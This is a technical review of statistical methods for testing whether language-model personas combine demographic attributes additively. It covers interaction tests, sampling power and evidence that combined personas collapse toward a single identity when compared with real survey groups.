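Every value of every attribute has its own coefficient. The regression needs all six attributes even though each test concerns only two. If many of the Muslim women in the sample happened to be poor, the effect of poverty would look like an interaction in a regression on gender and religion alone.

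A persona's residual is the difference between its actual and predicted answers. Addis averages the residuals of the personas in a crossed group, separately for each item or scale, and takes the length of the resulting vector. This *additive residual distance* is zero, apart from noise, if the two attributes do not interact. Otherwise, it grows with the size of the interaction, regardless of its direction.

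To tell an interaction from noise, the analyst needs the null distribution, the distances that would arise if no attributes interacted. Addis uses a method that David Freedman and David Lane published in 1983. It keeps each persona's predicted answers, flips the sign of the persona's residuals at random and adds them back to the predictions. This preserves the effects of single attributes because the predictions already include them. An interaction shifts the residuals of a whole group in the same direction, but after the flips about half are shifted each way, so the shifts cancel out. Addis creates 2,000 such datasets, refits the regression to each one and recalculates every distance.

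Earlier audits used tests whose null removes both the interaction and the single-attribute effects. In the permutation version, the *shuffle null*, each persona keeps its answers but receives another persona's attributes. This also removes the separate effects of being a woman and of being Muslim. Combined shifts in the shuffled data are therefore small, and almost any real group with sizable single-attribute effects shows a larger shift, so a significant result shows only that identity affects the answers in some way.

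Groups of different sizes also need different thresholds. If nine scores are uncorrelated and each has a residual standard deviation of 1, the average residual of n personas has a typical length of √(9/n) by chance alone, or 0.42 for a group of 50 and 0.09 for a group of 1,000. A single cutoff high enough for the small groups would miss real interactions in the large ones. Addis therefore standardizes each distance using the mean and standard deviation of that group's distances across the datasets.

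The last step corrects for the number of tests. Testing 738 groups with a 5% error rate for each would produce about 37 false findings on average. Addis records the largest standardized distance in each null dataset and flags a real group only if its distance exceeds 95% of those maxima. If no attributes interact, the chance of even one false flag, called the family-wise error rate, should then be about 5%. This assumes that personas' residuals are independent of one another and that each residual is as likely to be positive as negative.

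### Error rates with known interactions

The true interactions in real answers are unknown, so Rahul and colleagues built datasets in which they knew which interactions existed. They started from the answers of three models and calculated each synthetic persona's value by adding the overall average, the average shift for each of its six attributes, and its own leftover variation with a random sign. These data have realistic single-attribute effects but no interactions, so any interaction a test flags is a false positive. Rahul and colleagues then planted interactions in some datasets by shifting all the personas in chosen groups by a known amount.

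The table gives the results for the nine scores. The planted interactions have a size of one residual standard deviation.

| Measure and null | Datasets with a false flag | False flags per dataset | Planted interactions found | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rule, shuffle null | 100% | 66.1 | 47.9% | 6% |
| Old rule, Freedman–Lane null | 2.7% | 0.03 | 32.4% | 99% |
| Addis | 8.7% | 0.09 | 84.4% | 99% |

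The first two rows differ only in the null, so the shuffle null causes nearly all the false flags. The last two rows differ in what they measure, which explains the missed interactions. When the planted departure was 0.8 standard deviations and in the same direction as the group's existing shift, the repaired rule found 93% and Addis 90%. When a departure of the same size was at right angles to the shift, the repaired rule found 35% and Addis 97%. Another repair compares a group's distance from the average with the distance that addition predicts. It found only 37.6% of the interactions in the table's pattern because it still ignores direction.

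The 84% figure favors Addis because the planted pattern, which crosses gender identity with sexual orientation, is one that Addis had already flagged in real answers. Rahul and colleagues say that this makes it a poor basis for comparing methods. Smaller and more isolated interactions are much harder to detect. When Rahul and colleagues planted a single interaction in a randomly chosen group, Addis detected it 90% of the time if its size was one standard deviation, but 6% of the time if it was half a standard deviation. A group that Addis does not flag may therefore still contain a moderate interaction.

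The false-flag rate of 8.7% is less worrying because the rate ranged from only 2.6 to 7.0% in a larger calibration, which used 500 datasets for each of 22 combinations of model, scoring and generating method.

Rahul and colleagues also ran three existing tests that do compare groups with an additive prediction. Per-item regression fits a product term for each questionnaire item and corrects for the number of tests. PERMANOVA (permutational multivariate analysis of variance) tests all the groups formed by two attributes at once. MAIHDA is the multilevel method used for the London school results. In the table, the first two columns of figures are for continuous answers and the last three are for answers rounded to a questionnaire's categories, with planted interactions of two standard deviations.

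| Method | False flag, nine scores | False flag, separate items | False flag, rounded | Interactions found, rounded | Correct flags, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addis | 8.7% | 4.7% | 20.0% | 78.1% | 72% |
| Per-item regression, robust errors | 9.3% | 3.3% | 99.3% | 58.8% | 20% |
| Per-item regression, classical errors | 36.0% | 100% | 100% | 85.9% | 20% |
| MAIHDA | not run | not run | 96.7% | 76.0% | 28% |
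| PERMANOVA | not run | not run | 73.3% | 72.7% | 2% |

On continuous answers, ordinary regression is about as reliable as Addis if it uses robust standard errors. Classical standard errors assume that answers are equally noisy in every group. Robust ones (here HC3) drop that assumption, which alone cuts the error rate for separate items from 100% to 3.3%. When an interaction affected only one item, regression found it 97.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for Addis, which dilutes a change in one answer across the whole profile. But about half of the interactions that regression flagged in that test were false, compared with 2% for Addis.

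The figures for MAIHDA and PERMANOVA need more caution. Both methods are slow, so Rahul and colleagues ran them on only 30 datasets, all rounded. PERMANOVA cannot identify which group within a pair of attributes interacts, so a low share of correct flags for individual groups is nearly inevitable. MAIHDA does not control the family-wise error rate, and with 738 groups even a low error rate per group will usually produce at least one false flag. This is a reason not to use MAIHDA to pick out individual groups, but it does not undermine the additive shares that MAIHDA studies report, which come from the variance across all groups rather than a count of flags.

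### Rounding creates interactions

Most survey questions accept only a few answers, and rounding attitudes to those answers can make additive effects look like an interaction. In the first section's example, rounding turned two additive shifts of 0.4 from a hidden attitude of 3.0 into a one-point interaction.

That example had no variation between respondents. Suppose instead that the hidden attitudes within each group follow a bell curve, and that answers run from 1 to 5. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the interaction in the groups' average answers is 0.32 points. If it is 1, the interaction shrinks to about 0.01. Wide variation smooths out the jumps between categories because some respondents in every group are close to a boundary. Only the ends of the scale still distort the averages. Rounding therefore distorts the averages most when answers within a group barely vary. If a model's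 answers vary less than people's, rounding can also make the model and a human population look different even when their underlying attitudes combine in the same way.

In the datasets of Rahul and colleagues, rounding caused some departure from addition in 660 to 724 of the 738 groups. Most departures were far too small to detect, but an average of 3.35 groups per dataset departed enough that Addis was likely to flag them. Addis produced at least one false finding in 20.0% of datasets if flags in those groups do not count as errors, and in 40.0% if every flag counts, as the preregistered plan specifies. Rahul and colleagues report both figures.

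To find the cause of the extra flags, Rahul and colleagues ran a control experiment that kept the rounded noise but made the expected answers exactly additive. Addis then produced false findings in 4.7% of datasets, close to the intended 5%. The extra flags therefore reflect interactions that exist in the rounded answers but not in the attitudes behind them. Researchers predicting poll results should keep these interactions, because polls also record rounded answers. To learn how a language model combines identities, they should instead fit an ordinal model, which estimates the hidden scale and the boundaries between categories together.

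### Why interactions need larger samples

A test with the correct false-positive rate can still have little chance of finding a real interaction. Gelman explained why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018). Suppose N answers are divided equally among the four combinations of two attributes, with standard deviation σ within each. An average of n answers has variance σ²/n, and the variances add whether the analyst adds or subtracts the averages.

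The averaged effect of A compares one half of the answers with the other half. Its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is a difference of differences, so it involves four averages, each from a quarter of the answers:

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the averaged effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the averaged effect, its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so restoring the ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many answers. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the averaged effect has a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. The estimates that do reach significance will on average be more than three times the true value, because only an overestimate can pass the threshold.

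The factor of 16 applies only if the interaction is half the size of the main effect, as Gelman stresses in a 2023 post re-explaining the result. The table uses examples from that post.

| Effect of A with B | Effect of A without B | Averaged effect | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the averaged effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
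| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | the same |

A table in *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* shows the same scaling. With an averaged effect of 0.3 standard deviations, detecting an interaction of 0.6 takes 664 participants, and detecting one of 0.15 takes 10,624.

The ratio also changes if the interaction is compared with an isolated shift, which uses only two of the four groups. The isolated shift's standard error is √(8σ²/N), and the interaction's is only √2 times as large. A complete collapse is an interaction as large as the lost shift, so detecting it takes twice as many answers per prompt as detecting the shift. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes the equivalent case in human experiments. If a first study has 80% power to detect an effect, a second study with the same number of people per group has 51% power to show that a new condition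 eliminates it. If the condition removes only 70% of the effect, the second study needs four times as many people per group. Complete collapse is thus one of the easier interactions to detect, and partial collapse can require many more answers. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* extends this approach to 12 types of interaction, which differ in whether the second factor reverses, removes or weakens the effect of the first.

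These calculations assume groups of equal size. In general, the standard error of an interaction is σ√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + 1/n₃ + 1/n₄), so the smallest group contributes the most to it. If one group is thirty Black Republicans, the interaction's margin can't be smaller than the ±18 points for that group alone, however large the other three groups are.

Crossing more attributes makes the smallest groups even smaller. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) divides an American census dataset by gender, nationality and race. The median group has 14,719 people when the data are divided by gender alone. With all three attributes, the median group has 172 people and the smallest has five. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example in which six attributes produce 2,592 groups.

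Testing many groups requires an even larger sample. With 738 tests and a simple correction for their number, an estimate must be about 4 standard errors from zero to count as significant, compared with 1.96 for a single test. Keeping 80% power then requires about three times the sample. Van Dusen and colleagues observe that education researchers commonly drop interaction terms that miss a significance cutoff. At 10% power, that practice would remove nine out of ten real interactions, and the published model would appear additive.

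### Why more draws from a model do not solve it

A researcher can easily collect sixteen times as many simulated responses by repeating the same prompt. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 independent participants among the threats to valid conclusions, because the resulting confidence interval is far too narrow. Collecting more completions is the right way to enlarge the sample only if the researcher wants to know how one model answers one question under one exact prompt. Most studies make claims about a model's opinions or its treatment of a group, so the relevant sample includes the questions and the wordings.

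Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for ordinary test scores. If a model answers n questions K times each, the variance of its average score is

(variance between questions + variance within questions/K) / n.

Extra draws increase K, which shrinks only the second term. In Miller's example, where questions are marked right or wrong and their difficulty is evenly spread, going from one draw per question to two cuts the total variance by a third, and going to four cuts it by half. No number of draws can cut it by more than two-thirds. The formula also applies to interactions if each question's score is its own difference of differences. A thousand draws on a minimum-wage question can estimate the interaction on that question very precisely, but they provide no information about the interaction on immigration.

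Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always chooses its most likely answer, does not help either. Miller shows that this can triple the variance between questions, because a 51% chance of "yes" becomes a certain "yes". *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) adds that a temperature of zero leaves errors from the choice of wording untested.

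Survey statisticians express the loss of information as a design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of answers per question or prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts across several models and settings. The correlation was 0.171 and the design effect 5.15, so the responses were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones, and the published confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of responses to the same prompts would be equivalent to only about 2,050 independent ones (350/0.171).

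The correlation can be far higher between repeats of an identical prompt. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026), which simulated social media users with three small open models, found that answers to identical prompts were effectively deterministic. In that case, a thousand repeats provide little more information than one.

The wording of a prompt can affect a model's answers more than the persona does. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, gave two personality questionnaires to 13 open models. They crossed five personas with five equivalent versions each of the persona's description, the instructions, the question and the answer symbols (1 to 5, for example, or A to E). Answers to equivalent prompts typically differed by an average of half a point to one point on a five-point scale. For many questions, these changes explained more of the variation than the choice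 of persona did. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the personas may have contained little information about personality, so persona could matter more, relative to wording, in larger models and for attributes such as political party. Still, a researcher who uses one wording cannot separate its effect from the effect of the identities. Each prompt also needs to be repeated, because a study with a single answer per prompt can mistake chance variation between answers for an effect of the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares this mistake to the fixed-effect fallacy in psychology, in which researchers analyze a source of random variation as if it were fixed.

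The minimum-wage example from the first section, with its interaction of −3 points, shows how much the number of wordings matters. Suppose −3 is the average over all reasonable wordings, the interaction has a standard deviation of 6 points across wordings, and a researcher can make 40,000 draws in total.

| Design | Error from draws alone | Full standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 10,000 draws for each of the four prompts | 0.9 points | 6.1 points |
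| 100 wordings, 100 draws for each of the four prompts | 0.9 points | 1.1 points |

With one wording, an analyst who uses the number of draws as the sample size will report a margin of error of about ±2 points when the real one is ±12. The estimate could easily be −9 or +3, and either would look highly significant. The same number of draws spread over 100 wordings gives a usable answer. The correct analysis calculates one interaction per wording and takes the standard error across wordings. If the questions are also a sample from a larger set, the analysis has to allow for variation between questions too.

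In the audit by Rahul and colleagues, each persona appeared in one of 50 short scenes, such as a queue at a public office or a ferry landing. On the separate items, the largest scene effect exceeded the largest identity effect in all 13 open models. Personas that share a scene therefore lack the independence that Addis assumes. Leaving the scenes out of the regression raised the family-wise error rate to as much as 23.5% in one model, while including them kept it between 3.5% and 9.0%.

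The models tested are also a limited sample. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the usual methods for clustered data need about 50 clusters, and with panels of 11 to 20 models a nominal 5% test gives false positives 8 to 12% of the time. So an interaction that appears in all 13 models tested, several from the same developer, is weaker evidence about language models in general than 13 independent confirmations.

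## Combined personas compared with real survey groups

In real survey groups, the combined effect of several demographic attributes on answers is close to the sum of their separate effects, so a model that simulates these groups well should show nearly the same pattern. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested this by asking eight language models the questions from their 15 Pew waves. The models ranged from open models with 7–9 billion parameters to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They compared each persona's answers with those of the real group it described when at least 20 members of that group had answered the question.

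Their prompt casts the model as an expert demographic researcher. Given one question and a profile of one, two or three attributes, the model distributes 1,000 hypothetical respondents who fit the profile among the possible answers. The seven attributes have 31 values in total, giving 31 profiles with one attribute, 405 with two and 1,355 with three. The study measures the model's shifts against its response to a separate prompt about an average American. Because some profiles name a single attribute, the study can measure the shift from each attribute alone and detect losses that would be hidden if every profile combined all the attributes.

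### Errors in single attributes

The models make large errors even with single attributes. In the real survey data, religion produces the largest shifts on most topics, race on crime and the economy, and party only on political topics. GPT-4o-mini, which Rennard and Xypolopoulos use for most of their detailed analyses, gives party the largest shift on 12 of the 15 topics. It also makes the attributes' effects more similar in size than they are in the survey data. The table shows the average shift as the share of respondents who would have to change their answers.

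| Attribute | Real groups | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Party | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| Race | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| Religion | 8.8% | 9.3% |

An average can look right even when the model overstates some groups' shifts and understates others. On worry about paying bills, the real shift for people who earn $100,000 or more is 22%, while the model shifts them by 55% in roughly the right direction. On worry about jobs, the real shift for Hispanic respondents is 23%, but the model gives them exactly the same answers as the average American.

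Comparisons using other models and surveys also find exaggerated group differences. Smith's Pew Research Center study, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026), found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explain about 10% of the variation in real respondents' attitudes to gender roles but 60 to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys and found that the models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer.

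### How errors reveal which attributes a model used

These errors can show which attributes influenced a combined persona. Rennard and Xypolopoulos define a group's *error vector* as its simulated answer distribution minus its real one, option by option. If a model distorts the answers of Black respondents in one way and those of Republicans in another, its answers for a Black Republican persona should show both distortions when it uses both attributes, and only the first when it uses only "Black".

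In this invented example, the figures are errors in percentage points.

| Persona | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +12 | −12 | 0 |
| Republican | 0 | −12 | +12 |
| Sum of the two errors | +12 | −24 | +12 |
| Black Republican, as simulated | +11 | −13 | +2 |

The combined persona's error has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the error for "Black", 0.62 with the error for "Republican" and 0.93 with the sum of the two. This counts as a collapse because the error for "Black" is the closest match. Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the comparison for every pair of attribute values and every question. One attribute's error was a closer match than the sum in 75 to 81% of cases, depending on the model.

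| Model | One attribute beats the sum | Collapse index | Full sum wins with three attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (two waves) | 79.1% | 0.90 | 8.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (two waves) | 77.8% | 0.83 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 77.6% | 0.86 | not run |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.9% | 0.85 | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4% | 0.86 | 7.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 0.90 | 8.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 75.3% | 0.84 | 9.2% |
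| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 0.95 | 10.0% |

Cosine similarity ignores length, so the comparison tests the balance between the two attributes and not their overall strength. A combined error equal to half the sum of the two single errors still counts as addition because it points in the same direction as the sum. An attribute can count as lost even if it still has some influence. When the two single errors are equally long and at right angles, the combination counts as "collapse" whenever the weaker attribute has less than about 41% of the stronger one's weight.

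### What the contest would show under addition

A win rate of 78.4% means little unless we know how often a single attribute would win if the model did combine attributes additively. Noisy answers favor single attributes in this comparison, as they do in the comparison on real groups. The margins are also tiny, with a median difference of 0.023 between the two similarities and a difference below 0.01 in 34.7% of comparisons.

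The margins are small because a model's answers to a question tend to share much of the same error. For GPT-4o-mini, even the error for a randomly chosen third attribute has a median similarity of 0.84 with the combined persona's error, compared with 0.94 for the sum and 0.96 for the better single attribute. Similarly, *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) found that replacing a persona's entire identity in Mistral-7B moved the predicted answers by less than 2% of their error.

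Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore measured what the contest gives when the truth is known. They built artificial combined personas from GPT-4o-mini's actual single-attribute errors. In one set, the combined error was the sum of the two, and in the other it was the larger of the two alone. To both sets they added the model's own random variation, which they had measured by running one wave four times. The single attribute won 40.3% of contests when the errors truly added and 84.3% when the persona had fully collapsed. The *collapse index* places the real result between these endpoints:

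(78.4 − 40.3) / (84.3 − 40.3) = 0.87.

An index of 0 means addition and 1 means complete collapse. An index of 0.87 could mean that 87% of personas collapse completely and the rest are additive, or that nearly all of them collapse partially. With endpoints based on each model's own random variation, as in the table above, the index is 0.86 for GPT-4o-mini and ranges from 0.83 to 0.95 across all eight models.

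This answers the objection about small margins well, since the artificial personas have the same geometry. But it assumes that a model either adds the effects of the two attributes or collapses to one of them. A model might instead have a stereotype of Black Republicans that is separate from its stereotypes of either group. Such an interaction could also pull the combined error away from the sum and make a single attribute the closer match. If these interactions are irregular, they act like extra noise. Doubling the noise in the artificial personas lowered GPT-4o-mini's index only to 0.74, so moderate scatter around the sum would not explain the result.

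### The error in the average American

A more serious problem is that the models cannot reproduce even the average American's answers. This population error is 0.8 to 1.0 times as large as the error for a pair of attributes, and it is part of every other error vector. Adding the errors for "Black" and "Republican" counts it twice. If people's shifts add and the model's shifts add, the correct prediction for the combined persona is

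error for A + error for B − population error.

Without the subtraction, a model that adds perfectly can appear to collapse. Suppose that its population error on a question is (+20, −10, −10) and its error for A is (+20, −4, −16). Suppose also that it simulates the shift for B perfectly, so its error for B equals the population error. With the subtraction, the predicted combined error equals the error for A. The uncorrected comparison would therefore favor A alone over addition, even though the model used both attributes.

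Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated the comparison with the corrected formula and new endpoints. GPT-4o-mini's win rate for single attributes fell from 78.4% to 73.6%, while Gemma-2-9B's rose from 75.3% to 77.8%. With endpoints of 35.5% and 83.1%, GPT-4o-mini's index is 0.80, the lowest of the eight, and the highest is 0.95. The conclusion still holds, although the correction matters for the method.

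The same problem affects another prominent result, the weights that best reconstruct the combined error from the two single errors. In real groups, each shift had a weight of nearly 1. In the models, the median total of the two weights was only 0.98, and the larger weight typically made up 88% of it. Rennard and Xypolopoulos interpret this as a fixed budget of one identity's worth of influence. But they fitted the human weights to shifts and the model weights to errors, which include the population error. In the example above, a perfectly additive model would have weights of 1 and 0. If A's error were (+20, −4, −16) and B's were (+20, −16, −4), the additive result would be (+20, −10, −10), with weights of one half each, so the total would be 1 in both cases.

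They checked whether the pattern arose because some single errors were nearly parallel, which makes the weights hard to estimate. When the errors were nearly perpendicular, GPT-4o-mini's weights still summed to 1.02, and the larger weight made up 82% of the total. This check does not remove the population error from the fit, so a total near 1 is weak evidence of a budget.

A contest on shifts avoids the problem, because each shift starts from the model's own average American. It is also the only version that treats people and models alike. On the groups with at least 100 real respondents, the sum of GPT-4o-mini's two single shifts was the best match for its combined shift in 9.3% of cases. The ceiling, which is the rate for a perfectly additive model with the same random variation, was 29.7%. It is low because two identical runs of the model differ by about 12% of respondents, more than most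 single attributes shift its answers. Real groups reached about nine-tenths of their own ceiling. Rennard and Xypolopoulos give no equivalent figure for a fully collapsed model, so the contest shows a clear failure of addition but not how close the model is to full collapse. Together with the corrected index, it is the strongest evidence that GPT-4o-mini's attributes do not add.

### Three attributes

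With three attributes, the sum of the single errors competes against six alternatives, namely each single error and the error measured for each pair. The full sum won only 7.8 to 10.0% of contests in the seven models tested. For GPT-4o-mini, artificial personas put the rate at 67.2% under addition and 6.6% under collapse, so its observed 7.8% gives an index of

(67.2 − 7.8) / (67.2 − 6.6) = 0.98.

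A pair was the best match in 52 to 66% of cases and a single attribute in about a third. Rennard and Xypolopoulos conclude that a persona with three attributes behaves like one with at most two. It may reflect only one, because a persona with two attributes usually reflects only one itself. For example, the error for "Black, Republican and over 65" might match the error for "Black and Republican" because the answers for both personas mainly reflect party.

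### Which attribute survives

If a model must drop an attribute, it would do best to keep the one that matters more for the real group. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the attribute the models kept with the one that shifted real survey answers more on the same question. The two matched 53 to 58% of the time, 3 to 7 points more than chance. Almost all of that excess came from party, which the models kept more often when it mattered more.

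They then took how often the models kept each attribute and subtracted how often that attribute had the larger real shift. The result was +12.5 points for gender, +3.0 for income, −5.0 for religion and −9.5 for race. The deficit for race appeared on all 15 topics and was 11.4 points in the wave about racial issues. In GPT-4o-mini, it was concentrated in minorities. Black, Hispanic, Asian and mixed-race identities had deficits of 19 to 22 points, while "White" had a surplus of 16. Atheists and Jews also had deficits, of 21 and 23 points.

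Much of this pattern would appear in a model with no tendency to avoid race. If race has the larger real shift in 58% of pairs and the model picks one of the two attributes at random, it will keep race 50% of the time and show a deficit of 8 points. White respondents make up most of the population, so their answers are usually close to the average and "White" seldom has the larger shift. A random choice would therefore keep "White" more often than the real data warrant. Since the models choose almost at random, they should show deficits for influential attributes and surpluses for weak ones.

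Comparing the model's shifts with each other, without the real data, gives better evidence of a bias. For each pair of attributes, this comparison shows which single shift the model's combined shift more closely resembles. By chance, each attribute would be the closer match 50% of the time. Age was the closer match in 63% of its pairings, race in 39% and religion in 35%. Party outweighed race and religion but was outweighed by age, education and income, so the models are not simply answering from party. These results suggest that race and religion do lose influence when combined with other attributes, though less than the deficits for individual minorities imply.

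Race can still affect a model's voting predictions when the profile is much longer. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.1-8B the race, gender, age, education, ideology and political attention of 5,141 voters from a 2020 election survey. Removing race from the profiles raised the average error across racial groups by about 40% in both models. Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from within 1 point of the actual share to 18.5 points too low. Gender, by contrast, had too much influence, and Claude made the gap between men's and women's votes 3.6 times its actual size.

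Llama-3.1-8B also appears in the Pew comparison, where its race deficit was among the largest, so a difference between models cannot fully explain the contrast. The outcome being predicted probably matters more, since race is one of the best-known predictors of American votes, while the Pew questions range from local crime to science funding. Qi and colleagues also measured the effect of removing race from a full profile, but did not test whether its isolated effect stays intact. A model could lose much of that isolated effect and still estimate votes less accurately without race.

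### Before and after instruction tuning

Companies train models to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers, and this training might make the models less likely to base opinions on race or religion. To test this explanation, Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The base model cannot follow instructions reliably, so they presented the task as an unfinished database record, with two completed records as examples. They tested the tuned model with the same document and, separately, with the usual chat prompt.

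The base model already had a deficit of 10.8 points for race and 5.3 for religion. Tuning raised the race deficit by 0.6 points and lowered the religion deficit by 0.6, and the chat format changed each by no more than 0.4. The comparison could reliably detect a change of 5.9 points for race and 2.7 for religion, so it rules out tuning as the source of most of the deficit in this model.

Mistral-7B gave similar but less precise results. Its base model had deficits of 7.3 points for race and 3.6 for religion, and the test could detect only changes of at least 5.8 and 5.3 points, respectively. The test therefore provides little evidence about religion, because it could have missed a change as large as the whole deficit. Neither comparison covers the commercial models, whose base versions are not public.

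This finding concerns which attribute a model keeps, and tuning could still affect how much of a persona it keeps. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) found that internal representations of different personas became more alike as the descriptions grew richer, considerably more so in tuned models than in base ones. The study also compared personas of up to four attributes with real groups that disagreed strongly. The groups that differed most in reality did not reliably differ most in simulation, and the best correlation was 0.30. However, choosing only groups with strong disagreements narrows the range of real differences, which by itself tends to weaken a correlation. The study also did not compare combined personas with an additive prediction, so it supports the general finding of lost detail more than the specific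 finding of collapse.

### Changes to the prompt

A user might hope to prevent collapse by asking differently. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried several changes and found none that helped.

The prompts listed attributes in a fixed order, so the first one might have been more likely to survive. Reversing the order left the surviving attribute unchanged in 76% of cases for Gemma-2-9B and 88% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The first attribute survived about half the time in either order.

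*Response format.* In the first format, the model estimated how 1,000 people would answer. Most simulations ask a model to be one person, so in a second format the model played individual respondents, about ten for each profile and question. In a third, the researchers read the model's probabilities for the answer letters directly. Across five models, single attributes won between 75.3% and 83.4% of contests in all three formats.

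The individual format needed its own calibration because ten respondents give a noisy distribution. At that sample size, a single attribute would win 54.9% of contests under addition and 79.1% under collapse, so the observed rate of about 78% corresponds to an index of roughly 0.95. Doubling the number of respondents per question for Mistral-7B lowered the raw rate from 77.8% to 74.4% and the index from 0.95 to 0.86. Collapse persists in this format, but its estimated strength depends on how well the calibration accounts for noise.

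Explicitly telling the models to integrate both identities, the most obvious remedy for collapse, did not work. In GPT-4o-mini, the win rate of single attributes went from 79.4% to 79.5% with this instruction and to 79.0% when the model was asked to reason step by step. In Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate rose from 79.7% to 83.1% with the instruction and 85.5% with step-by-step reasoning. These are raw rates, so the increase could reflect noisier answers instead of stronger collapse.

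The tests of attribute order and explicit instructions each covered only two models and one or two waves. Rennard and Xypolopoulos did not test the order of the answer options or the long interviews and life stories that some researchers use instead of a short list of attributes.

### Accuracy and the sampling-noise floor

The contests show how a model combines attributes, but a survey researcher mainly cares whether the answers are right. The real answers are themselves estimates from a limited sample, so even a perfect simulation would not match them exactly. For a group of n people whose true answer shares are p₁, p₂ and so on, the expected mismatch is approximately

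½ × √(2/(πn)) × the sum of √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) over all the answers.

For thirty Black Republicans and four equally popular answers, this gives noise of about 13%. An audit that ignored this noise would make models look worst on small groups even if they were equally good at groups of every size.

Rennard and Xypolopoulos also measured the noise directly by splitting each real group into random halves and comparing their answers.

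| Attributes in the profile | Error of GPT-4o-mini | Difference between two halves of the real group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 23.8% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 26.9% | 14.7% |

The last column overstates the noise that a perfect simulation would face. Each half contains only half the respondents and both halves are noisy, so the expected difference between them is twice the mismatch between a perfect simulation and the full group. GPT-4o-mini's error is still far above the noise at every level. Adding attributes has little effect on its accuracy after accounting for the rising noise, as one would expect if the model makes little use of the extra information.

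Sampling noise also explains why the model seems to simulate unusual combinations less accurately. The error for Republican atheists is 27.7%, but 9.9 points of that is expected sampling noise, and the remaining 17.8 points is less than the average error for typical profiles. Among groups with at least 100 respondents, Rennard and Xypolopoulos found no significant relationship between how unusual a combination was and how badly the model simulated it. Simulations of certain groups may still be less accurate for other reasons. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

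More capable models are more accurate but no better at combining attributes. GPT-4o's error is 17 to 19%, and Mistral-7B's is 33 to 36%. GPT-5.5's error is more than a third lower than GPT-4o-mini's on the same questions, yet a single-attribute persona beats the combined persona just as often with both models.

### Adding real shifts and simulated shifts

If collapse were the main cause of these errors, a researcher could avoid it by prompting for each attribute separately and adding the shifts. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried this for pairs of attributes, first with the models' single-attribute answers and then with real survey answers for each attribute.

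| Model | Combined persona | Sum of the model's own shifts | Sum of the real shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.8% | 24.7% | 6.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.6% | 32.2% | 6.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.5% | 35.8% | 6.1% |

Adding the models' own shifts made the errors slightly larger, while adding the real shifts cut them by roughly three-quarters or more. The results in the last column look better than they should because the members of a crossed group also belong to both of its parent groups. But the sum of the real shifts still predicted well when the shifts and the crossed group came from separate halves of the respondents.

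Adding a model's own shifts can make its estimate less accurate. Suppose two attributes each raise real agreement by 5 points, so people with both are 10 points above average, but a model exaggerates each shift to 10 points. Adding the model's shifts puts this group 20 points above average, which is 10 points too high. A collapsed persona that keeps only one shift gives the correct 10 points. Collapse can therefore hide exaggeration, which would appear in full if only the collapse were corrected.

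Miscalibrated single attributes and collapse are therefore separate faults. Miscalibration currently causes nearly all of the inaccuracy. If a developer corrected it but not the collapse, a combined persona would still be wrong by about the size of the shift associated with whichever identity the model ignored.

In *Composable Parametric Demographic Injection for Values Survey Simulation*, Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) show that training can partly address both faults. Using real answers to the World Values Survey, they trained a small module that adds to a model's weights for each attribute value, such as a country or an age group. They then added together the modules that matched a profile. With Llama-3.1-8B, they measured how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. This distance was 0.169 for combinations absent from training, compared with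 0.265 for ordinary persona prompts. It was 0.172 for combinations in general, so the modules worked just as well in new combinations.

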